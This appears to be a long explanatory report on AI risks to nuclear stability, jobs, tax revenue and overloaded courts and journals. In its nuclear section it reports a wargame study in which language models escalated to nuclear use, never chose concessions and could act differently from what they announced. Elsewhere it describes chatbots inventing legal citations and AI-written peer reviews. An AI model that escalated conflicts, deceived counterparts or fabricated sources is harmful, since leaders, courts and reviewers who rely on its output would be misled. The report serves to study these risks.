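A country may react to the possibility of a successful first strike long before anyone can carry one out. In a study summarised in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and was more concerned that AI would encourage people to take enormous risks. ScienceBlog's account of the study adds that countries might seek the ability to strike first to gain bargaining power, with no intention of attacking.

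Countries can't be sure what their rivals intend. Suppose a country believes that an enemy's AI can track its missile trucks. In a crisis, it might send the trucks out of their bases, allow local commanders to launch the missiles, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. If the enemy sees the trucks leave and concludes that an attack is coming, both countries are in more danger, even if the AI has never found a truck. The enemy also can't easily prove that its AI is unable to track the trucks, because that would mean revealing what its sensors can detect.

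Fear can also start an arms race, and fewer agreements now exist to prevent one. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. American plans for a much larger missile defence, called Golden Dome, give rivals another reason to worry. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even so, Russian and Chinese planners may prepare for a system that works better than expected.

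A country that feels exposed can hang netting over a road within days, but more durable protection takes much longer. The US Navy made its next class of missile submarines its top priority in 2013, and Stefanick reports that building them is still its top priority.

### Less time and more advice

In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he didn't expect a real attack to begin with so few missiles. AI might help officers like him by checking a warning against other data more quickly. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernising its nuclear command system and that AI could improve how it processes and verifies information.

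Better warning systems can also make people trust alarms too much. Suppose a surprise attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and the warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years. About 99% of alarms are then false. If AI reduced false alarms to one every fifty years, about 95% of alarms would still be false, but officers who had never seen a false alarm would probably be more inclined to believe the next one.

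The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that people tend to trust a machine over their own judgement. It also predicts that AI will give commanders lists of options that omit more creative solutions, and will leave them less time to think. For example, a leader might gain two minutes from faster analysis but lose five because the enemy's forces also act faster.

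Some leaders may even want less human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy might doubt that a president would order retaliation, but an automatic system would retaliate without waiting for that order. Automatic retaliation would also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

AI-directed attacks on nuclear facilities could also bring nuclear weapons into a conventional war. The Arms Control Association says India launched such an attack during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, but gives no details. If that is true, the attack may be the closest thing to observed harm in this field, although neither country used a nuclear weapon.

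### A simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers can't test AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they simulate one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns.

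On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the model that took the action knew when this had happened.

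In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of all-out nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
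| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both by accident |

The first column may slightly overstate actual use, because a model could jump straight to threatening an all-out attack without firing anything. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear actions led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, and it reached the tactical nuclear level in all eight. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline could give very different advice when time is short, which is when a leader might rely on it most.

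The game's rules probably account for much of the escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a restrained player would tend to lose. A nuclear strike could win the game, whereas a real leader would expect to lose cities. But the rules don't explain everything, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns under the same rules without going beyond nuclear signalling.

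Payne also had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates. Newer models have replaced the three he tested and may behave differently. But earlier simulations had broadly similar results. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

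Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models could still influence the people who do. A January policy paper from the Heritage Foundation (2026), an American think tank, used GPT-5.1 to simulate scenarios including American first use of nuclear weapons and a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam. An official could read such a paper without knowing how the model behaves under different rules or deadlines.

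### What governments have agreed

Governments have made more progress on limiting AI's role in the launch decision than in the advice that precedes it. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have expressed support for human control in some form. It lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

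These statements are not binding, and their wording varies. In May 2026, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing the president's decisions as well as carrying them out. The commitment by Biden and Xi is narrower and covers only the decision itself. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but has opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them.

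Suppose an AI system reports 200 incoming missiles, recommends three responses and tells the president that four minutes remain. The president chooses one, so a human has made the decision, but almost everything the president knows about the attack came from the system. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of what human control means. The Arms Control Association says that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put human control into practice.

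It also reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. Little is public about what those systems do or how much commanders rely on them. The association wants governments to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and to move away from plans for immediate retaliation. Giving leaders more time would also help with false alarms that have nothing to do with AI.

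Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear questions. But such an agreement would be hard to verify, because inspectors can't easily check whether an AI model wrote a president's briefing, whereas they can count missile silos.

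## Workers, wages and tax revenue

Workers lose bargaining power when employers need them less, even if they keep their jobs. A translator, for example, has less bargaining power if the client could use a machine draft instead. How much this hurts workers depends on their savings and their other options, which the usual measures of AI's effect on jobs leave out.

### Exposed jobs and vulnerable workers

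Economists usually measure a job's exposure to AI by listing its tasks and judging how many a language model could speed up. In one widely used version, a task counts fully if the model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. If a model alone could halve the time for four of a job's ten tasks and would need extra software for two more, the job is 50% exposed. A high score could mean that AI will replace the worker or that the worker will get more done.

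Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement*, combine this measure with an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could get through losing their jobs. The index has four parts and covers 356 occupations that employ 95.9% of American workers.

| Part of the index | What it measures | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Typical wealth in the occupation, excluding homes, businesses and cars, minus unsecured debts | People with savings can search for longer |
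| Transferable skills | How similar the occupation's skills are to those used elsewhere, especially in large and growing occupations | More jobs are within reach |
| Local job market | How densely jobs are packed in the places where the occupation's workers live | More employers are nearby |
| Age | The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score | Older people find new work less often |

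Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, average them with equal weights and rank the occupations. A score of 14 means that the average worker in an occupation has more adaptive capacity than 14% of American workers.

Of the 37.1 million US workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million have jobs with above-median capacity to adapt to displacement, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. They are mainly clerks, secretaries and receptionists, and 86% of them are women. Women are also overrepresented among exposed workers in France, where they hold 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs but only 49.5% of all jobs, according to *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*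 (Loupia, 2026).

The vulnerable American workers make up the largest share of employment in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. The differences are modest, though, with the share ranging from 2.4% to 6.9% across metropolitan and smaller urban areas. Large cities have the most such workers because of their size.

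Exposure to AI alone is a poor measure of how vulnerable workers are. Software testers and secretaries are almost equally exposed, at 60% and 59%, but testers score 97 for adaptive capacity and secretaries score 14. If a tester in Seattle lost his job with $60,000 in savings and expenses of $4,000 a month, he could look for work for 15 months. If a secretary in Laramie lost hers with $3,000 in savings and expenses of $2,500 a month, she would have to borrow or take whatever job she could get after about five weeks. Unemployment benefits would give both of them more time, but she would still have far less. If the local university had cut several secretaries at once, she would also be competing with her former colleagues for work.

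These scores describe occupations, and people in the same occupation can differ greatly. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent his whole career at one small company. The index also relies mainly on evidence from isolated job losses. If AI reduced demand for testers, web developers and designers at the same time, the tester's transferable skills would help him less, because the jobs he could move to would be scarcer too.

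The index is least informative about people who are starting their careers. A 23-year-old tester with student debt gets the same score of 97 as a colleague with ten years of savings, and a graduate who has never been hired has no occupation to score. Yet the evidence that AI is already affecting employment is strongest for young workers.

### Fewer first jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative to the rest, compared with 15% a year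 earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Employment of young people in exposed jobs fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in these jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay has not fallen in the same way, so there is little sign so far that AI is lowering wages for people who have jobs.

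The 19% gap could exist even if none of these young workers became unemployed. If ten people become electricians instead of programmers, what would have been 100 workers in each occupation becomes 90 programmers and 110 electricians. The gap is then 18%, although everyone has a job. Something like this may have happened, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2%. But employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11%, so young people still did worse than older workers.

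It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. They see the later fall in employment as a delayed result of that hiring slowdown, since a firm that stops hiring shrinks only gradually as people leave. This could explain the start of the decline but is less convincing for 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates, a common alternative explanation, had peaked.

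Education is a harder problem for their result. Young people's employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The difference falls to about 9 points once the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. But AI itself may hurt graduates in particular, because it is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. In that case, accounting for education hides part of AI's effect.

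Job losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, which is the best sign that AI is involved. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

### Why the findings differ between countries

Studies from other countries seem to contradict one another more than they do.

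| Country | Young people | Total employment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fewer hired in exposed jobs | No widespread job losses |
| France | Fewer permanent hires, especially in exposed jobs | No discernible fall at firms that use AI intensively |
| Canada | Weaker job growth, but little evidence that AI cut hiring | Growth in most jobs, whatever their exposure |
| Sweden | Harder to get jobs in AI-related fields | Fewer job adverts, mainly because of a weak economy |

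The French results come from *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank, the Banque de France, published in October 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. That is a substantial loss for people looking for their first steady job, but employees also left or lost their jobs less often. If a firm hires two fewer graduates but keeps two employees who would otherwise have left, its headcount stays the same.

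Large effects on young people can also disappear in national totals. Fewer than 10% of the workers in the American sample are aged 22 to 25. If the share is 8%, and 57% of them started out in the more exposed jobs, an 11% fall in their employment in those jobs reduces total employment by only about 0.5% (0.08 × 0.57 × 0.11). Normal economic ups and downs could easily hide that. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that in Sweden, employment of older workers rose while younger people struggled to get jobs in the same fields.

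Canada is a more genuine case of disagreement. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. They found weaker growth among people aged 15 to 29 than among those aged 30 to 49, but could not separate the effect of AI from the effects of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

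The American payroll sample contains few very small firms and relatively many exposed occupations, and it shows a larger gap than national surveys do. The gap in the whole American economy is therefore probably smaller than 19%.

Where AI has reduced hiring, the people who miss out on jobs have no employer to bargain with and no right to severance pay. The damage can also last. Manning and Aguirre cite research showing that people who enter the labour market during a recession can earn less for years afterwards. Firms that hire few beginners may save money at first but have fewer experienced workers later.

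### If employers and governments need people less

So far, the evidence shows that some careers have become harder to enter, but some writers expect much larger changes as AI improves. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put inequality and unemployment among five risks that each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective precautions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments therefore have practical reasons to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken, even if nobody intends harm.

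Competition makes the process hard to stop. Suppose ten haulage firms each employ 50 dispatchers, and one replaces them with AI and cuts its prices by 10%. The other nine may prefer to keep their dispatchers, but they will lose customers if they do. Countries may face similar pressure if a rival's AI-run administration or army works faster than theirs. Voters could normally ask the government to step in, but Kulveit and colleagues think that when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others too. As income shifts from people to companies, so does the money available to fund campaigns or newspapers. In their worst case, people permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, even though no AI system has seized power.

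Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) but focus more on powerful people. They expect companies to replace workers first by not hiring juniors and then by cutting more senior jobs. Once powerful people get their income mainly from AI, they have little financial reason to invest in everyone else. Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil neglect their citizens.

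The American and French hiring data fit the beginning of this account, but they don't show that the rest will follow. If firms were moving up from junior to senior roles, the decline should eventually reach experienced workers, but by June 2026 it had not. Firms may also hire fewer juniors in a weak economy and resume hiring them when it recovers.

### How much tax comes from work

Most governments depend heavily on work for their revenue. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions together bring in about half of its members' tax revenue. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and rents, so the share from work is somewhat lower. Taxes on purchases, which people largely pay out of their wages, bring in much of the rest. The US federal government depends even more on income and payroll taxes. In 2024, according to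 the Congressional Budget Office, 49% of its revenue came from individual income tax and 35% from payroll taxes, but only 11% from corporate income tax.

A simplified example shows what could happen if income moved from workers to owners. Suppose a country has a national income of 100 and taxes wages at 35% and income from capital, such as profits, at 20%.

| Situation | Wages | Income from capital | Tax revenue | Share of revenue from wages |
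|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 | 29 | 72% |
| AI shifts income to owners, no growth | 40 | 60 | 26 | 54% |
| The same shift, but the economy grows by 30% | 52 | 78 | 33.8 | 54% |

Without growth, tax revenue falls by about 10%, just as more people may need help. The government could make up the loss by raising the tax on capital from 20% to 25%. With growth, the government collects 4.8 more than before, even though wages have fallen. That would cover most of the 5.2 that workers lose in after-tax pay, and raising the tax on capital to 21% would more than cover the rest.

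In the last row, the government has more money but depends less on workers to provide it, which is what worries Drago and Laine. The government can pay for better schools and pensions, but if it chooses not to, it loses less revenue than it would have before.

### The comparison with oil states

Governments funded mainly by oil are the closest thing to a real test of this argument. Oil brings in a lot of money and needs few workers, so a ruler can pay for an army and a palace without taxing the public or asking for its consent. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for their wealth.

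Such comparisons may mislead, because many oil exporters were autocracies before they found any oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969. It saves much of the revenue in a public fund and still taxes wages heavily. If AI works like oil, the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter more than the money.

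Oil states also show that people can lose political influence without becoming poor. Qatar's citizens receive free health care and education and pay no income tax on their wages, but they can't vote their ruler out.

AI differs from oil in ways that could make it better or worse. Unlike oil, it may make teaching and medical care cheaper, so the public could benefit directly as well as through the government's budget. On the other hand, even the richest oil state needs people to drive its tanks and run its ministries, and an autocrat may have to give in if his soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems could do the soldiers' work, he would no longer need their consent, and the history of oil doesn't show what would happen then.

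### Reasons the larger argument may fail

AI may increase the demand for many kinds of work. Suppose AI lets an accountant prepare twice as many tax returns, and the price of a return falls. If customers then order three times as many, firms need 50% more accountants. If customers order only 20% more, firms need 40% fewer. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, describes both effects and says that studies can't yet determine which is stronger overall. It also notes that some companies blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons.

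Surveys of employers are mixed. A May 2026 survey analysis by the Banque de France found that euro-area manufacturing and services firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This may be because growing firms can more easily afford AI. But when the bank asked some 7,000 French firms about their own use of generative AI, they expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, as Genre and Parpais report. A job that complements today's AI also may not complement a better one. Accountants, for example, lose their advantage if a future system can also check the returns and advise the clients.

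Cheaper goods could make up for lower wages. If a worker's pay falls by 10% and prices fall by 20%, she can buy 12.5% more than before. But AI can't easily make land cheaper. If 40% of her spending goes on housing and only the other prices fall, her cost of living drops by 12%, and she can buy only about 2% more. So far, even this gain is uncertain, because the firms in Genre and Parpais's survey don't expect their selling prices to fall significantly. Lower prices also wouldn't restore her power to bargain for shorter hours or a safer workplace.

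Voting rights don't depend on having a job, which seriously weakens the claim that people without economic value lose their influence. Retired people produce little that an employer would pay for, yet governments in many democracies are very reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. However, workers tend to support pensions too, because they expect to retire one day and have retired parents. If most voters depended on public payments, there would be fewer workers to share that interest, although the people receiving the payments would be a majority of voters.

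Votes still don't guarantee a stable income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded savings account since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the payment roughly in half. Alaskans could still vote, but they could not strike to restore the full payment.

Taxes on capital could replace much of the lost revenue, as in the simplified example, but only if the government is able to tax that capital. A French insurer that replaces clerks with an American AI model will probably make a larger profit, which France can tax. But part of what the insurer used to spend on wages goes to an American company, whose profits France may be able to tax very little. A country with its own AI companies is in a better position, though those companies can threaten to move abroad.

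Governments have changed taxes before, but reform usually takes years, and international agreements on taxing companies take longer. Owners also have more money to lobby against a tax once AI has made them richer. A government could therefore give everyone a share in a public investment fund now, while workers still provide most of the government's revenue and can strike if it fails to honor those shares. If AI changed little, the fund would still belong to the public.

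## Courts, journals and other institutions that must check what they receive

Workers who have lost bargaining power can still take an employer to court, but that helps only if a judge has time for the case. AI can swamp courts and journals because it makes claims and papers much easier to write, while people still have to check them.

Suppose an office can check 100 submissions a week and receives 90. It keeps up, but an increase of just over 11% would start a backlog. If AI raises the number to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a week. After half a year, 1,300 submissions are waiting, and a new one waits 13 weeks to be checked. The staff could stop the backlog from growing by spending a third less time on each submission, but they would make more mistakes. The table assumes that they get 2% wrong at the normal pace and 6% wrong when they hurry.

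| Situation | Received per week | Checked per week | Backlog after 26 weeks | Wrong decisions per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90 | 90 | 0 | About 2 |
| More submissions, same care | 150 | 100 | 1,300 | 2 |
| More submissions, hurried checks | 150 | 150 | 0 | 9 |
| More submissions, AI speeds up careful checks | 150 | 150 | 0 | 3 |

Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that when people save time by writing submissions with AI, whoever has to find the mistakes spends some of that time instead.

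### Invented citations and a surge of lawsuits

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, most of them concerning people without lawyers. Lawyers still submit such material too. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026.

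Both counts come from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database, which mostly covers cases where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Some of the growth may be because judges and opposing lawyers now look for fakes. But the database can't include fakes that nobody noticed.

The number of new lawsuits is probably a larger burden. From 2005 to 2022, American federal courts received an average of about 23,000 civil cases a year in which a party had no lawyer, excluding prisoners' cases. In the 2025 fiscal year they received 41,490, as Shah and Levy (2026) report in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, and the share of such cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) puts the count for 2026 at 29,323 by May, a faster pace than in 2025.

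Almost all the extra cases came from people who were suing, not from defendants. The increase was concentrated in fields such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise, hardly increased. Shah and Levy also ran AI-detection software on 200 complaints from each year, including some by lawyers. The software flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026.

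State courts, which handle most American cases, may receive even more AI-written material. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases. The researchers used a detector they had adjusted for legal language.

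This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because people can use AI to write a lawsuit they would have filed anyway. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that household debt grew over the same period and that federal agencies cut back enforcement in 2025. Both could push people into court without a lawyer, and they would affect the simpler cases most, because people with patents can usually afford lawyers.

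Federal filings by people without lawyers also increased during the Great Recession, an official at the National Center for State Courts told MLex in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Official data show a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, while Georgetown Law reports a rise of 42% between 2008 and 2012. The recent rise was steeper than either, at 52% from 2023 to 2025, so debt seems unlikely to explain all of it.

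*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares these cases with petitions in the same courts from prisoners, who presumably have less access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among people outside prison, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. A change affecting everyone in a particular court is therefore unlikely to explain the increase. The comparison doesn't rule out debt as a cause, though, because prisoners' petitions rarely concern credit cards. All three researchers work for an AI company, micro1.

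Evidence from other countries is more limited. Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 cases involving people without lawyers to judges in the last fiscal year, up from 477 the year before. The court's figures don't show whether AI contributed to the rise (EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026)).

### More paper in each case

American court cases also produce more paperwork now. By spring 2025, a typical case without a lawyer led to 23.3 docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because the number of cases also grew, this meant 158% more entries per court. Cases with lawyers produced 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

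Surprisingly, Shah and Levy found that cases were taking no longer to finish. The courts may have had some spare capacity, or judges may be spending less time on each document. Hurrying would lead to mistakes rather than delays, and the study didn't measure mistakes.

Courts can't add capacity quickly. The US Congress sets the number of federal judges and last passed a comprehensive expansion in 1990. In British Columbia, the appeal judge Susan Griffin warned in October that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). People with sound claims may have to wait while judges read irrelevant filings.

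Defendants also bear part of the cost. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers say that companies that collect mortgage payments are facing lawsuits full of invented citations and debunked arguments. A company has to pay someone to answer even a hopeless claim. Shah and Levy worry most about government agencies, which are often the defendants in civil rights, immigration and benefits cases and can't easily hire more lawyers.

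Many courts can fill up at once because people everywhere can use the same chatbots, even though one overloaded court doesn't directly overload another. All but six American states had more federal cases without a lawyer in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

### Reviewers who use AI

Journals and scientific conferences depend on peer review, in which other researchers, usually unpaid, check a paper before publication. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, scanned the reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. The results caused a controversy in November 2025.

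The papers themselves contained much less AI writing than the reviews, so the reviewers responsible for checking them had apparently handed more of their work to AI than the authors had. The software classified only 1% of the 19,490 manuscripts as entirely AI-generated and another 9% as more than half AI-generated, according to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*.

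If each review had a 21% chance of being entirely AI-generated, a paper with four reviews had about a 61% chance of getting at least one AI-generated review (1 − 0.79⁴). The chance that all four were AI-generated was 0.2%, so nearly every paper probably still had a human reader. But the organisers had fewer independent human opinions than they thought. An AI review may be no worse than a hasty human one, though researchers complained of vague feedback and invented references.

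These figures depend on the software's accuracy. When Pangram tested it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, it classified none of them as entirely AI-generated. That is reassuring, although the company ran the test itself.

ICLR allows authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* explains that the conference can also reject a careless reviewer's own papers. This is a serious threat to researchers whose careers depend on publishing, but it does little to deter a reviewer who hasn't submitted a paper.

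A publisher that receives too many submissions can also stop accepting them for a while. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld did so in February 2023, when it was getting about five times its usual number. Federal courts, however, can't refuse to hear cases wholesale.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

Rewards can attract more bad reports. In April 2019, the maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data, started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real software flaws. They ended it on 31 January 2026 to reduce the number of bad reports, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

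Suppose a software project pays a $1,000 bounty for each real flaw reported to it. A careful researcher who spends 20 hours on a report with a 50% chance of success earns an average of $25 an hour. Someone who spends five minutes on an AI-written report with a 1% chance earns an average of $120 an hour. If each report takes the maintainers an hour to check, finding a real flaw takes them an average of two hours when the reports are careful and 100 hours when they are careless.

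LWN describes the milder measures that Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried first. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked somewhat better but not well enough. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the notice that ended the programme said payments gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems.

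Stenberg didn't object to AI itself. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. The project still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, which is hardest on honest researchers who can't afford to work unpaid. Good reports also take time to handle, as other maintainers have learned from the thousands of real flaws AI has found in their software.

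### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Even scientists testing their own ideas can fall behind. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

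Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced. The survey recruited through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users. Many of its authors also work for Google, which sells AI.

A growing backlog of ideas is less worrying than a backlog of court cases. A laboratory with 30 ideas and time to test 10 can choose the best 10 and drop the rest, but a court must answer everyone who files a lawsuit. The backlog of ideas becomes more dangerous if scientists publish ideas they haven't tested properly, because reviewers then have to catch the mistakes. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and says peer review needs new approaches to keep functioning.

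### People who could not afford to be heard

The effort of writing a lawsuit kept out good claims as well as bad ones. A tenant with a strong case but no lawyer might have given up after reading the court's rules. Because the number of federal cases with lawyers has stayed about the same, many of the people now suing on their own may be people who would not otherwise have sued.

Some people who sue without a lawyer get a settlement. Before AI, about 390 of their cases settled each quarter within 180 days of filing. By spring 2025, more than 900 did. Over the same period, dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500. Some defendants may be paying small sums to avoid a lawyer's bill, but the mix of outcomes is about the same as before, which suggests that the new cases are no weaker than the old ones.

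*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Among recent complaints by people without lawyers, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with strong signs of AI writing and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints contained more citations but did not win more often. This may not contradict the overall figures, because a detector is most likely to flag text that people copied unchanged from a chatbot. The flagged complaints came more often from people with no earlier case in the sample, so they aren't mainly the work of habitual litigants.

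### How well AI can check

Automated checking works best where there is a clear rule. A program can check a formal mathematical proof step by step, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein to test it. Legal citations fall in between. A database search can quickly show that a cited case doesn't exist, and the non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records.

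Other errors are harder to find. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* also lists real citations attached to the wrong case name, cited pages that don't support the argument, and altered quotations. Each needs a different check. A lawyer can cite a real case accurately and still make an argument that hurts the client.

AI tools that look up legal sources before answering are not reliable enough to use without human checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of these tools' answers. Newer tools may do better, but an office using one with even a 5% error rate would still need people to check its work.

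Better AI might not reduce the number of mistakes that get through. In Lijo's model, a person checks a draft only for as long as it is worth the time. Suppose each hour of checking finds half of the remaining errors, and the person stops when only one is likely to be left. A draft with eight errors takes three hours and a draft with four takes two, but both end up with one error. The final draft becomes more accurate only once the AI is so good that nobody needs to check it.

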